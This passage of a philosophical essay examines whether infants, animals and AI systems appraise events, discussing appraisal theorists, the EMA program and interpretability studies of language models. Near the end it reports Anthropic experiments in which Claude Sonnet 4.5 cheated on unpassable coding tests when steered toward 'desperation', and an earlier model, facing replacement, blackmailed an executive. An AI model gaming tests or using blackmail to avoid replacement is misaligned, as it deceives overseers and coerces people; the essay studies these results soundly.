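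Scarantino thinks this is part of a wider pattern he calls the Elastic Strategy. When critics point out that animals have emotions without language, Solomon and Nussbaum answer that judgments do not require language. When critics mention unconscious emotions or bodily feelings, defenders reply that judgments can be unconscious or bodily too. He concludes that the theory has become unfalsifiable or, at best, trivially true. Its defenders might insist that trees and single-celled organisms do not judge, but he suspects they would end up saying that even a tree "judges" where the light is coming from. Even if they denied this, they would be claiming only that emotions are among the many things infants and animals can do.

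Scarantino offers a human case that stretches the word further. If a second picture replaces a first within 30 milliseconds, people say they did not see the first one, and they guess what it showed no better than chance. Yet in a study by Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares, people with a snake phobia sweated more after hidden pictures of snakes than after neutral ones. They also rated their arousal, dislike and lack of control much the same as when they could see the snakes. Scarantino calls this "blindfright" and argues that it is fear without any of the usual marks of judgment. A componential theorist could reply that sweating and vague unease are only fragments of an episode of fear, though the same might be true of some fear in infants.

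Scarantino's objection does not show that a broad notion of judgment must be empty. The word "vehicle" covers both bicycles and lorries but still excludes tables. Nussbaum needs a way to tell whether a creature judges without first determining whether it has an emotion. She might, for example, require that its reaction change when it learns more about the object. The dog with the plastic bag would pass this test, while a creature that kept reacting the same way would fail it, however frightened it looked.

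### What Lazarus and Zajonc disagreed about

Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1980s. In a 1980 article with the slogan "Preferences need no inferences", Robert Zajonc claimed that affective reactions can come before cognition and need not depend on it. A rabbit that waited to work out whether a nearby movement was a snake would be too late to escape. Zajonc also appealed to infants and animals, which have emotions but cannot process information in sophisticated ways. Lazarus replied in 1982 and 1984, defending his view that emotion requires appraisal.

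Kappas (2006), in *Appraisals are direct, immediate, intuitive, and unwitting…and some are reflective…*, reports a consensus among commentators that much of the dispute between Zajonc and Lazarus was about the words "emotion" and "cognition". Zajonc's arguments mostly concerned simple liking and disliking, such as preferring Camembert to Brie, whereas Lazarus wanted to explain emotions such as anger and fear. Zajonc also reserved "cognitive" for what happens after perception, while Lazarus accepted that appraisals could be automatic and unconscious.

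Kappas thinks Magda Arnold had already combined the two positions in 1960. If someone jabs a finger towards our eyes, we flinch even when we know he means no harm. Arnold concluded that we must have estimated the danger immediately and without reflection. She held that we can like or dislike a sensation before we have identified its source, and that newborns do so too. Reflection may come later and change the first estimate. On this account, Zajonc's findings support appraisal theory. Kappas partly blames the confusion on Lazarus, who had introduced the phrase "cognitive appraisal" to emphasize complex, conscious judgments. Lazarus later said he had become more impressed by how instantaneous appraisal can be.

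Part of the disagreement was empirical, so better definitions would not have removed it. Experiments could establish whether a rabbit bolts before it has recognized a snake, and could investigate whether some simpler kind of evaluation always comes before an emotion. But the more broadly appraisal is defined, the easier Lazarus's claim is to defend and the less informative it becomes. If any processing that distinguishes a snake from a stick is an appraisal, it is hard to imagine an emotion about a snake that lacks one.

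### Three levels of appraisal

The three levels at which Scherer's checks can run come from a proposal he made with Howard Leventhal in 1987:

- Sensory-motor: unlearned connections link a sensation to a feeling and a movement. The ground shakes, which is unpleasant, and the muscles contract.
- Schematic: a stimulus retrieves an evaluation that the individual has learned. A child whom a dog once bit is frightened as soon as she sees another dog.
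- Conceptual: the individual works out what the event means. In an example from Scarantino, a pilot notices that his plane has become lighter, checks his instruments, does some arithmetic and realizes that he will run out of fuel over the ocean.

If appraisal can occur at the first two levels, a theorist can hold that every emotion requires appraisal but that appraisal does not require concepts. The theorist replaces "judgment" with "appraisal" in claims 1 and 2 and rejects the revised claim 2.

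The levels leave open which appraisals an infant can make. Moors and colleagues report that Leventhal and Scherer suggested every appraisal variable can be processed at every level. Other theorists think that novelty and pleasantness need only simple mechanisms, while judging whether an act violates a norm needs more complex ones. The second view seems more plausible, because a newborn could find a bitter taste unpleasant through an unlearned connection, but it is hard to see how she could recognize unfairness that way.

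Scarantino warns that "appraisal of danger" may hide more than it explains if it covers both a pilot's calculation and a reaction to a picture the viewer did not consciously see. The two differ in speed, awareness and the brain structures involved. He still prefers appraisal theory to the view that emotions are judgments, because "appraisal" covers only kinds of evaluation, whereas Solomon's "judgment" also has to cover feelings and bodily changes.

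Moors is less worried about variety. She counts a process as cognitive if it uses or produces representations, and her requirements for a representation are minimal. But she avoids calling appraisal cognitive because many readers take the word to mean conscious or verbal. She answers the complaint that her notion of appraisal includes everything by saying that it is broad about the mechanism but not about the result, which has to be a value on an appraisal variable. A lamb that runs towards a bucket when hungry and ignores it when not hungry could therefore be appraising the bucket, whatever mechanism its brain uses.

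### Surprise and anger in infancy

Appraisal theorists expect emotions to appear in a certain order, because an infant cannot have an emotion that depends on an appraisal she cannot yet make. Moors and colleagues say that newborns can already appraise things as pleasant or unpleasant. Citing work by Scherer, Marcel Zentner and Daniel Stern (2004), they say an important change comes at about nine months, when infants seem to start appraising whether an event was expected and reacting to surprises accordingly. A younger baby might notice that a toy was new to her but not that it differed from the one she had reason to expect.

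Renée Baillargeon's experiments in the 1980s complicate this date. Babies of about four months looked longer when a screen seemed to pass through a solid box than when the box stopped it, perhaps because they expected the screen to stop. The two findings are compatible if a baby can detect a mismatch months before it affects the rest of her behaviour, but then being able to make an appraisal would not be enough for the emotion that usually goes with it.

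Moors and colleagues also say that an infant's general distress divides into anger and sadness once she can perceive differences in agency. To test this, researchers would need some sign other than an angry look that a baby perceives agency. A simpler explanation is that a baby may look angry when someone holds her arms because she has something to push against, and may look sad when left alone because she doesn't.

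### Sheep, rats and bees

Moors and colleagues believe that many animals can make rudimentary appraisals, and cite a study of lambs that Lara Désiré, Isabelle Veissier and two colleagues published in 2004. Because lambs can't report their appraisals, the researchers varied features of events that correspond to appraisal variables and recorded the lambs' behaviour and heartbeats. Sudden events startled the lambs and made their hearts beat faster. Unfamiliar events made them turn towards the object and affected their heartbeats differently. A follow-up study with sheep in 2006 found that the effects of suddenness and unfamiliarity depended on each other.

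These experiments are better evidence than a lamb's frightened look, because the researchers controlled what the lambs had to evaluate. But suddenness and novelty are among the simplest appraisal variables. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats startle as a reflex, which differs from an emotion because it does not depend on an evaluation. Turning towards an unfamiliar object is harder to dismiss as a reflex, because a lamb that knows the object does not turn towards it in the same way.

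Judgment-bias tests examine whether an animal's emotional state affects its evaluations. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl trained rats to press a lever after one tone to get food, and not to press it after another to avoid a burst of noise. Some of the rats then lived in unpredictable conditions, with changes such as damp bedding. When the researchers played tones between the two, these rats were slower than the others to respond to tones close to the food tone, as if they thought food was less likely. In 2020 Malgorzata Lagisz and colleagues combined 71 such studies of 22 species. Animals in better conditions generally responded more "optimistically", but the effect was small on average.

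Critics point out that a rat may respond slowly because it is less hungry or less active, not because it expects something bad. Tests that make animals choose between two actions reduce this problem, since doing nothing no longer counts as pessimism. Even a result without this problem would show only that an animal's state affects its evaluations, much as angry people in Keltner's experiments were quicker to blame others. It would not show that an evaluation had produced the state, or that the animal felt anything.

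The range of animals that pass the test is a further reason for caution. In 2011 Melissa Bateson and colleagues shook honeybees for a minute to simulate a badger attacking the hive, and found that the bees were then more likely to treat an ambiguous smell as a sign of something bitter. Some readers will conclude that bees have emotions, and others that the test detects something much simpler.

### The dilemma

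If appraisal requires concepts, assent or conscious thought, infants and most animals don't appraise, and if emotions require appraisal, they have no emotions. If appraisal requires only sensitivity to how an event bears on an individual's goals, they can appraise, but simple programs may be able to as well. The scheduling program computes values on more appraisal variables than the lamb experiments tested.

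The three levels do not help to show that the program lacks emotions. It has no sensations or learned associations, and it reaches its result by applying rules to explicit values. In this respect it resembles the pilot more than the baby. If it lacks emotions, the reason is probably not that its processing is too simple.

If appraisal is only a cause or a component of emotion, a theorist can grant that the program appraises without having to accept that it is afraid. But if emotions are judgments, a theorist who defines judgment loosely enough to include newborns may have to accept that the program is afraid. Nussbaum could insist that the judgment concern the creature's own flourishing, but she would then need to explain how a newborn meets this condition without any conception of its own life.

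### Looking for the difference elsewhere

If complexity does not separate a lamb from the program, bodily regulation might. A lamb has to stay warm, fed and uninjured, and its reactions to events help it do so. The program goes on running whether or not the file arrives. Regulation is an attractive explanation of why things matter to the lamb, but it cannot be enough for emotion, because trees also regulate themselves. It also doesn't exclude every machine, since an engineer could build a robot that had to keep its battery charged and its motors cool. Discounting the robot's regulation because the robot is not alive would make life the criterion instead of regulation.

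Arnold thought that even a newborn's liking or disliking leads to an impulse to act, and that emotions are felt action tendencies of this kind. If we drop "felt" from this definition, the original scheduling program still doesn't qualify, because its record has no effect on anything. But a robot vacuum cleaner that backs away from the top of a staircase would qualify. Scherer thinks emotions evolved to loosen the connection between stimulus and response, so we could exclude the vacuum cleaner by requiring a flexible response. But that might also exclude a very young baby, who can do little except cry and squirm, and it would admit a program that chose between several servers.

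Putting "felt" back into the criterion would exclude the program if it feels nothing, and would include lambs and babies if they have feelings. Felt affect also explains why people worry about frightened sheep and not about overdue files. But babies and lambs can't report their feelings, so we have to judge by how closely their brains and behaviour resemble those of human adults. That evidence is fairly strong for a lamb and much weaker for a bee. A program might imitate the behaviour without having anything like the brain. Felt affect may still be the right criterion, since a feeling can matter even if it is hard to detect. Scarantino would object that this criterion rules out unfelt fear, which he thinks is possible.

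The remaining proposal appeals to evolutionary function. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Plutchik held that eight basic emotions are adaptations found in all organisms and date back some 600 million years. He identified each with a type of behaviour, such as fear with protection. His account covers infants and animals, but also organisms far simpler than most people would call emotional. Such claims are also hard to prove, because emotions leave no fossils and a useful trait need not have evolved for its present use. Darwin noted that the gaps between the bones of a young mammal's skull make birth easier, but young birds and reptiles, which only have to break out of an egg, have them too.

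Paul Griffiths avoids this problem by classifying some emotions by ancestry. A chimpanzee's threat display looks unlike human anger, but the same muscles move in the same order, so he counts the two as versions of one trait, like a human arm and a whale's fin. The scheduling program shares no ancestors with us, so it cannot have fear in this sense, but neither could octopuses if they evolved something like fear independently. We can use ancestry to tell whether two creatures share an inherited trait, but not whether traits with different origins have the same function. An artificial heart, for example, pumps blood although it did not evolve. If fear is defined by its function, as a pump is, the program's lack of ancestors is irrelevant, but if it is defined by ancestry, as mammals are, no machine could be afraid.

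## Existing systems, and whether what they compute is appraisal

The argument about machines requires that the software really appraises, which has so far only been assumed. The scheduling program is too simple to be a fair test. Some researchers have built programs that revise their evaluations as their plans change, and others have looked for appraisals inside language models, the systems behind chatbots. Whether any of these systems appraises depends both on how it works and on what "appraisal" means.

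### Two definitions of appraisal

Moors defines appraisal functionally, as any process that turns a stimulus and other conditions, such as goals, into appraisal values. The process must produce at least a value for goal relevance or urgency. She leaves the mechanism open because it is hard to establish which mechanism produced a response. The scheduling program meets this definition, since it checks goal relevance first.

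A stricter definition requires the process to evaluate what an event means for the individual's own well-being. Lazarus comes close to this by treating appraisal as detecting harms and benefits. *EMA* (Marsella and Gratch, 2009) likewise describes appraisal theories as concerned with events of "personal significance".

The two definitions lead to different conclusions about an insurance assessor who visits a flooded house. She finds that the water has ruined the owner's workshop, that the council had neglected a drain and that nobody can save the machinery. She has worked out how the flood bears on the owner's goals, who caused it and how much anyone can do about it, but she is not upset. The owner has reached the same conclusions and is furious. If appraisal requires only the right inputs and outputs, both of them have appraised the flood, but on the stricter definition only the owner has.

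Moors could exclude the assessor by requiring the goals to be the appraiser's own. She would then have to say what makes a goal someone's own, which is what people dispute about programs.

The example also separates three abilities that are easy to confuse in a machine: representing an emotion concept, as the assessor does when she understands the word "furious"; appraising an event for someone else, as she can with the flood; and appraising it for oneself, as the owner does. Most adults can do all three, but a machine might have one ability without the others.

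### Whether an assigned goal is a concern

Someone who thinks programs can have concerns might point to a night guard at a warehouse. The goal of keeping thieves out came to her from her employer, but it directs her attention and actions just as one of her own would. When a window breaks, she drops what she is doing, and if the telephone is dead, she looks for another way to call the police. On Moors's account, people do not choose their most basic goals either. If an assigned goal differs from a concern in neither its origin nor its effects, it is hard to see what else could distinguish them.

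The best reply is that the guard has other things to lose. A burglar might injure her, and if she lets one in she may lose her job and think less of herself. If none of this were at stake, she might not care about the warehouse at all. The assigned goal became her concern because it was connected to things that already mattered to her, and the scheduling program has no such things to connect its goal to.

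A defender of the program can answer that such connections have to end somewhere. The guard doesn't want to avoid pain for the sake of some further goal, and perhaps on-time delivery is basic for the program in the same way. But pain is bad for the guard whatever she wants, while a late file seems bad for the program only in the sense that it gets a bad score.

Going further requires a theory of well-being, and philosophers disagree about that too. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a program has well-being as soon as its goals count as wants, and the strict definition is then not much stricter than Moors's. If well-being consists in pleasure and freedom from suffering, a program without feelings cannot appraise, even on theories in which emotion requires no feeling. If it consists in flourishing as a living thing, no present machine can appraise. Anyone who uses the strict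 definition to exclude programs relies on one of the last two theories or something like them.

### Programs built on Ortony, Clore and Collins

Many early emotion programs used the theory that Ortony, Clore and Collins published in 1988. It suits programmers because its definitions translate almost directly into code. To apply the definition of fear, a program need only check whether an event is undesirable and still to come.

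Marsella and Gratch list Clark Elliott's early program of 1992 among the many models in which appraisal causes emotion. They point out that such models can appraise an event differently depending on whether it concerns the agent or someone else. Ortony, Clore and Collins use the same distinction when they define pity as displeasure at an event that is bad for another person. A program can therefore contain separate rules for its own misfortunes and other people's. But the rules for its own misfortunes concern whatever goals the programmer listed under its name, so they do not show that it has anything at stake.

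These programs also go beyond what two of the theory's creators now claim for it. Clore and Ortony treat appraisals as descriptions of an emotion, not as steps that produce it. A program that computes "undesirable" and "someone's fault" and then outputs "anger" uses the description as a procedure. It may classify situations well, but on Clore and Ortony's view its steps need not resemble what happens in an angry person.

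The emotion words such a program produces also depend on a table that its designers can change without altering its evaluations. Gratch and Marsella (2004) described an earlier version of their program EMA, which treats emotion as the result of appraisal and other mechanisms. That version matched appraisals to emotions using a table based on Ortony, Clore and Collins. After comparing the program with people's reports, Gratch and Marsella added a condition that anger requires some control over the event, which brought the table closer to Lazarus. If a colleague destroys a year's work and nothing can restore it, the program evaluates the loss in the same way under both tables, but the revised table gives only sadness, while the earlier one also gives anger.

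### EMA and the pigeon

EMA ("EMotion and Adaptation") keeps a record of past events, the current situation and what may happen next, including which actions would cause or prevent which events. Each possible state has a probability and a utility, a number for how good or bad it is. A set of detectors continuously reads this record and computes appraisal values for each relevant state. A state is relevant if it has a nonzero utility for some agent, or could affect a state that does.

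Like the scheduling program, EMA calculates a threat's intensity by multiplying its likelihood by the value of the goal it threatens. But EMA's appraisals also affect what it does. If it appraises a threat as uncontrollable, it tries to get away, and if it has some control, it makes a plan. Marsella and Gratch call the emotion labels "primarily a convenience", since the appraisal values determine the response.

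They illustrate the model with an accident in their laboratory. They were filming two actors when a pigeon flew in through the window. In 2.6 seconds, one actor raised her eyebrows, backed away, lifted an umbrella as if to hit the bird, lowered it, covered her mouth and then moved forward to help. Marsella and Gratch gave EMA a description of the scene, and it went through these stages:

| What EMA represents | Appraisal | Label | Response |
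|---|---|---|---|
| An unexplained sound | Unexpected | Surprise | Turns towards the sound |
| A bird is approaching and may attack | Injury is undesirable, uncertain and hard to prevent | Fear | Runs away |
| The bird is now far enough away to hit | Injury is still undesirable, but EMA has more control | Anger | Plans to raise the umbrella and strike |
| The bird is caught in the other actor's hair | The threat to EMA has gone, but the bird may be hurt and EMA can help | Anger | Helps the bird |

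The change from fear to anger shows a full cycle of appraisal, response and reappraisal, which is the kind of recursion Scherer and Lewis describe. At first the bird is too close for EMA to use the umbrella, so control is low and EMA flees. After 300 milliseconds in the simulation, fleeing has created enough distance to swing it. EMA's detectors register the change and raise the value for control, even though EMA did not flee to get room to swing. The injury is as undesirable as before, but the new appraisal leads to a different response.

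EMA also has a simple mood. EMA adds up the intensities of all appraisals with the same label, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1, and adds that number to the intensity of each new appraisal with that label. Suppose an event produces hope at 0.5 and fear at 0.45. If the mood contains 0.1 of hope and 0.3 of fear, the adjusted values are 0.6 and 0.75, so EMA responds to the fear. Earlier events can influence its response to an unrelated one.

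The match with the actor is weaker evidence than it looks, because Marsella and Gratch chose the utilities and many of the delays after studying the video, and they say the scene could be encoded in other ways. The last stage also seems wrong, because the actor appeared worried about the bird, not angry. They offer the simulation as an illustration rather than a test.

### Whether EMA appraises

EMA appraises by Moors's definition, with one reservation. The definition covers the whole route from the stimulus to the appraisal values, and in the pigeon demonstration Marsella and Gratch supplied the first part of that route themselves. They scripted the moment at which EMA "perceived" the bird, and wrote a special rule for the inference that it might attack. They can accept this because they distinguish inference, which works out what is happening and may be slow, from appraisal, which they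 see as a quick reading of the result. Connecting EMA to a camera and a program that recognizes birds would remove the reservation.

The strict definition is harder to satisfy. The record contains the proposition "injured" with a large negative utility, but EMA has no body that a pigeon could injure. EMA can also appraise the same event from the bird's perspective, with the same kind of calculation, using the utilities it attributes to the bird. The utilities listed under EMA's name differ mainly in that they guide its actions. That difference may be enough for someone who defines concerns by what they do, but a lawyer can let a client's interests guide everything she does in court without those interests becoming part of her own well-being.

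Unlike the scheduling program, EMA can change the utilities and probabilities it has been given. If its plan for reaching a goal is likely to fail and it has little control, it can cope by lowering the goal's utility, which corresponds to caring less about the goal. It can also lower its estimate of how likely a bad outcome is, which Marsella and Gratch call wishful thinking. People also cope in these two ways.

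The same ability makes it harder to believe that anything is good or bad for EMA itself. A man who persuades himself that his health doesn't matter will still suffer when he falls ill, so he can be mistaken about what is good for him. If EMA reduced the utility of injury to zero, it is hard to see what it would be mistaken about, because the injury is only a proposition with a number attached. A robot that could physically break would be a better candidate, but we would still need to explain why damage is bad for the robot and not only for its owner.

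Marsella and Gratch treat appraisal as a cause of emotion. EMA does not model bodily reactions, so its emotional responses consist of labels, expressions, changes of belief and intentions to act. If an emotion is a readiness to act, EMA may have one, but if an emotion is a feeling, EMA has at most what usually precedes it.

More recent agents tend to learn more and rely less on hand-written rules. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 298 studies, about a quarter of which dealt with how agents generate emotions or reason about them. It reports that appraisal variables remain difficult to compute and that the models are hard to scale up. It describes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, as one remedy. The dice-throwing program based on Moors's later theory goes further and drops patterns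 of appraisal values.

Having an agent learn its values would partly answer the objection that somebody typed them in, though designers still choose the reward. The survey describes these agents in two ways. In one passage an agent appraises its surroundings to "infer its internal emotional state", and in another it generates that state. An agent can only infer a state that already exists, so if appraisal produces the state, there is nothing to infer beforehand. Engineers who confuse inferring an emotion with generating one can easily mistake a program that works out which emotion would be appropriate for one that has it.

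### Appraisal concepts inside language models

Language models learn to predict the next piece of a text from what precedes it, and nobody wrote appraisal rules into them. A model passes the text through a series of layers, and its internal state at each layer is a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for appraisals in these activations.

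Tak and colleagues used 6,800 short descriptions of emotional events. The people who described the events had chosen the emotion they felt from 13 options and rated the event on 23 appraisal variables, such as how pleasant it was and who was responsible. The researchers asked ten models to name the person's emotion, and analysed only the descriptions for which a model chose the same word as the person. In all ten models, information about the emotion became clear around the middle layers. Copying part of the activation from one description into the processing of another could make the model give the first description's emotion for the second.

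The experiments on appraisal used only the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. For each appraisal variable, the researchers fitted a formula that predicted the person's rating *r* from the activation **x**:

*r* = **v** · **x** + *b*

Here **v** is a direction in activation space, and *b* is a constant. Moving the activation along **v** raises the predicted rating. Because the directions for different appraisals overlap, the researchers removed from each one the part that the others could account for. They multiplied the remainder, **z**, by a number that set the strength of the change, then added the result to the activation at the ninth layer.

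The model's answers mostly changed as appraisal theory predicts. Increasing the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and reducing it made "guilt" more common. Increasing pleasantness led to more joy and pride. The same changes had no effect in late layers and gave implausible results in early ones. A test that increased both pleasantness and other people's responsibility is hard to interpret, because the paper's text reports more pride while the figure caption reports more joy. Joy would fit the theory better, since pride usually goes with one's own achievements.

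The intervention changed the answers but may not have done so by changing an appraisal. In the data, angry people usually blamed someone else, so a direction fitted to ratings of blame may also represent anger. Removing the other appraisals from the direction does not remove anger from it. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals in the model may only be correlated with emotions, or that emotions may influence appraisals rather than the reverse.

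Another reason not to treat the result as support for appraisal theory in people is that a model trained on human writing could easily have learned the shared beliefs about anger and blame that Parkinson suspected were behind people's questionnaire answers. The model's answers would then agree with appraisal theory because people write about anger that way, whether or not blame causes their anger.

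Like the assessor, the model reads about an event in someone else's life and works out how that person felt. If its internal values for blame and pleasantness help it reach the answer, it may be appraising the event for that person. The task doesn't bear on any goal of the model's own, except perhaps giving the right word.

Funded by the AI company Inflection AI, *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) accepts that an artificial system may have representations that play the same role as human appraisals. Its example is a representation that an event threatens an important goal and that control is low. But the paper credits current systems only with "emotion-related competencies" and assumes that they feel nothing. A person's appraisal of a flood may help him name an emotion, but it also changes what he attends to and what he is ready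 to do. To play the same role, a model's appraisals would have to affect its own behaviour in a similar way.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for effects on behaviour in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "afraid" and "worthless", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion and told it not to use the word or its direct synonyms. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They called the resulting direction an emotion vector.

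An emotion vector represents a concept. The vector for "afraid" captures roughly what stories about frightened people have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that the same method could find vectors for hunger or soreness, so finding a vector for a state is weak evidence that the model has that state.

Other results look more like appraisal on someone else's behalf. In one test, a user happily writes that a dose of Tylenol has taken away all his pain and asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers. His cheerful words were the same in both versions, so the model was responding to what the dose meant for him rather than to his tone.

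The best candidates for appraisals that the model makes on its own behalf come from an experiment on its preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. From these they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

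They then split the activities in half and steered the model on one half, adding an emotion vector to its activations as it read each activity's name. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously level with another would be chosen about 77 per cent of the time after gaining 212 points and about 15 per cent of the time after losing 303. Across the 35 vectors they tried, those most strongly associated with preferred activities also raised the scores most.

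These results show that the vectors influence the model's choices, but not that an appraisal activated them. In that respect, steering resembles Keltner's experiments, which began with anger and measured its effects. The researchers also looked for emotion concepts rather than appraisal variables, so the study does not show whether the model computes separate values for relevance, congruence and control before "blissful" or "hostile" becomes active.

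The researchers gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. In one example, the "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed. When the researchers steered with that vector, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time at the strongest suppression and about 70 per cent at the largest increase. In one case where they had increased the vector, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in what it wrote.

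In another test, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced and had discovered an executive's affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs without steering, 72 per cent with moderate steering towards "desperate", and none with equally strong steering towards "calm". An obstructed goal thus activates a representation that changes what the system does. This is close to what a componential theorist expects of appraisal and action tendencies, though the representation is of an emotion rather than an appraisal value.

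### Whose desperation it is

The "desperate" vector also became very active when the model read the executive's email begging a colleague to keep his affair private, so it responded to his predicament as well as the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, but neither was specific to the assistant, because the model used much the same ones for two invented people in conversation. High activity in the vector is therefore not enough to show that the model has appraised anything for itself.

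This sharing does not settle the question, because a person may also use one concept of desperation for herself and for others. But her own desperation drives her actions in a way that someone else's usually does not. By that test, the desperation in the programming tasks was the assistant's, since it affected what the assistant did.

The test gives an awkward result for fictional characters. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the assistant to a character the model is writing about. If the model wrote a novel about a desperate thief, a representation of desperation would presumably affect what the thief did, but few people would conclude that anything was at stake for the model. Unlike the thief, the assistant can send real emails and change real files. This makes its actions important to other people, but it doesn't settle whether the success of those actions is good for the model.

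A better case might be an event that could happen to the model itself. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about the possibility of Anthropic retiring it, the fully trained model showed more activity on "brooding" and less on "cheerful" than the version that had only learned to predict text. But the model may only have been working out how an assistant in that position would reply, and the later training helped determine the answer.

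Training also complicates the objection about assigned goals. Nobody assigned a score to each of the 64 activities, and the model's preferences before and after the later training were highly correlated. The main exceptions were harmful and unsafe activities, which the fully trained model preferred less. Its preferences therefore come partly from human writing and partly from the company's decisions. Adams and Aizawa would have less reason to object that someone else had assigned the content of each one. But a learned preference could still have nothing to do with the system's well-being.

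### No sign of a lasting state

A person who has had bad news can stay sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of such a persistent state in the model. The emotion vectors mostly follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and can change from one phrase to the next. They also trained a detector to recognize a speaker's emotion even when it was hidden or irrelevant to the conversation. It did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, but in ordinary documents it responded weakly, and the passages it responded to had little emotional content.

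They leave open whether a state persists, since their methods may have missed one. A language model can also look back at any earlier part of a conversation as needed, so it could appear consistently worried without a persistent state, by retrieving the same worry at each step.

Componential theorists would have to decide whether such repeated retrieval can make up an emotional episode. Scherer's definition does not obviously require a single underlying state to persist through the coordinated changes. The lack of a body, which Sofroniew and colleagues list among the differences from human emotion, is a more serious obstacle.

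They call what they found "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of people with an emotion and that depend on representations of emotion concepts. They say that these do not imply subjective experience, and they do not address whether a machine could have any. Since they were studying their employer's product, outside assessments are useful. The neuroscientist Nicole Rust, discussing the findings in The Transmitter (*What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*), compares this functional sense of "emotion" to the memory of a laptop, which stores and retrieves information without remembering anything as a person does. She would prefer a different word for Claude's states, but admits that one is hard to find.

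Rust accepts that the states reflect more than which words often occur together, because steering changes what the model does. But she goes further than the evidence when she writes that the "desperate" pattern prompted the model to work more efficiently as it used up its computing allowance. Sofroniew and colleagues observed only that the pattern was active at that moment, and did not report steering it in that case.

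Rust also concludes that something like emotion can exist without feelings, because there is no evidence that Claude has any. Lack of evidence is a weak basis for that conclusion, and a hybrid theorist would say that without feelings these states are not emotions anyway. Her other observation bears more directly on appraisal. She writes that emotions help keep people alive, whereas Claude does not need to survive as we do. If she is right, Claude's evaluations may guide its behaviour very effectively without being about its own well-being.

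### The systems compared

The table applies Moors's functional definition. Under the strict definition, a system with no well-being of its own does not appraise, so "part" and "precursor" would both become "none". "Undecided" means the answer depends on a question that neither the system's workings nor the theory settles. The column for hybrid theories follows Greenspan rather than Goldie and Helm, so an evaluation without feeling can count as part of an emotion.

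| System | Causal reading | Componential reading | Judgment-identity reading | Hybrid theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs built on Ortony, Clore and Collins | Precursor, if assigned goals count as concerns | Part, if assigned goals count as concerns; more only if the result drives other components | None, unless applying a rule to a listed goal is a judgment about the program's own good | Part, because nothing suggests that the program feels displeasure |
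| EMA | Undecided: emotion if a readiness to act is enough, precursor if the emotion must be felt | Part, with an action tendency as a second part; a whole episode only if it needs no body | Undecided: it revises its beliefs and goals, but may have no good of its own to judge | Part, because its mood is a set of numbers with no known feeling |
| Llama 3.2 1B naming a person's emotion | None, because it evaluates the event for the person who described it | None, for the same reason | None, because any judgment is about someone else's life | None, because neither the evaluation nor any feeling is known to be its own |
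| Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as an assistant | Undecided: depends on whether it computes appraisal values and whether the goals are its own | Undecided: depends also on whether repeated brief activations can form an episode without a body | Undecided: depends on whether it judges its own situation or represents a character's | Undecided: depends on whether the evaluation is its own and whether it feels anything |
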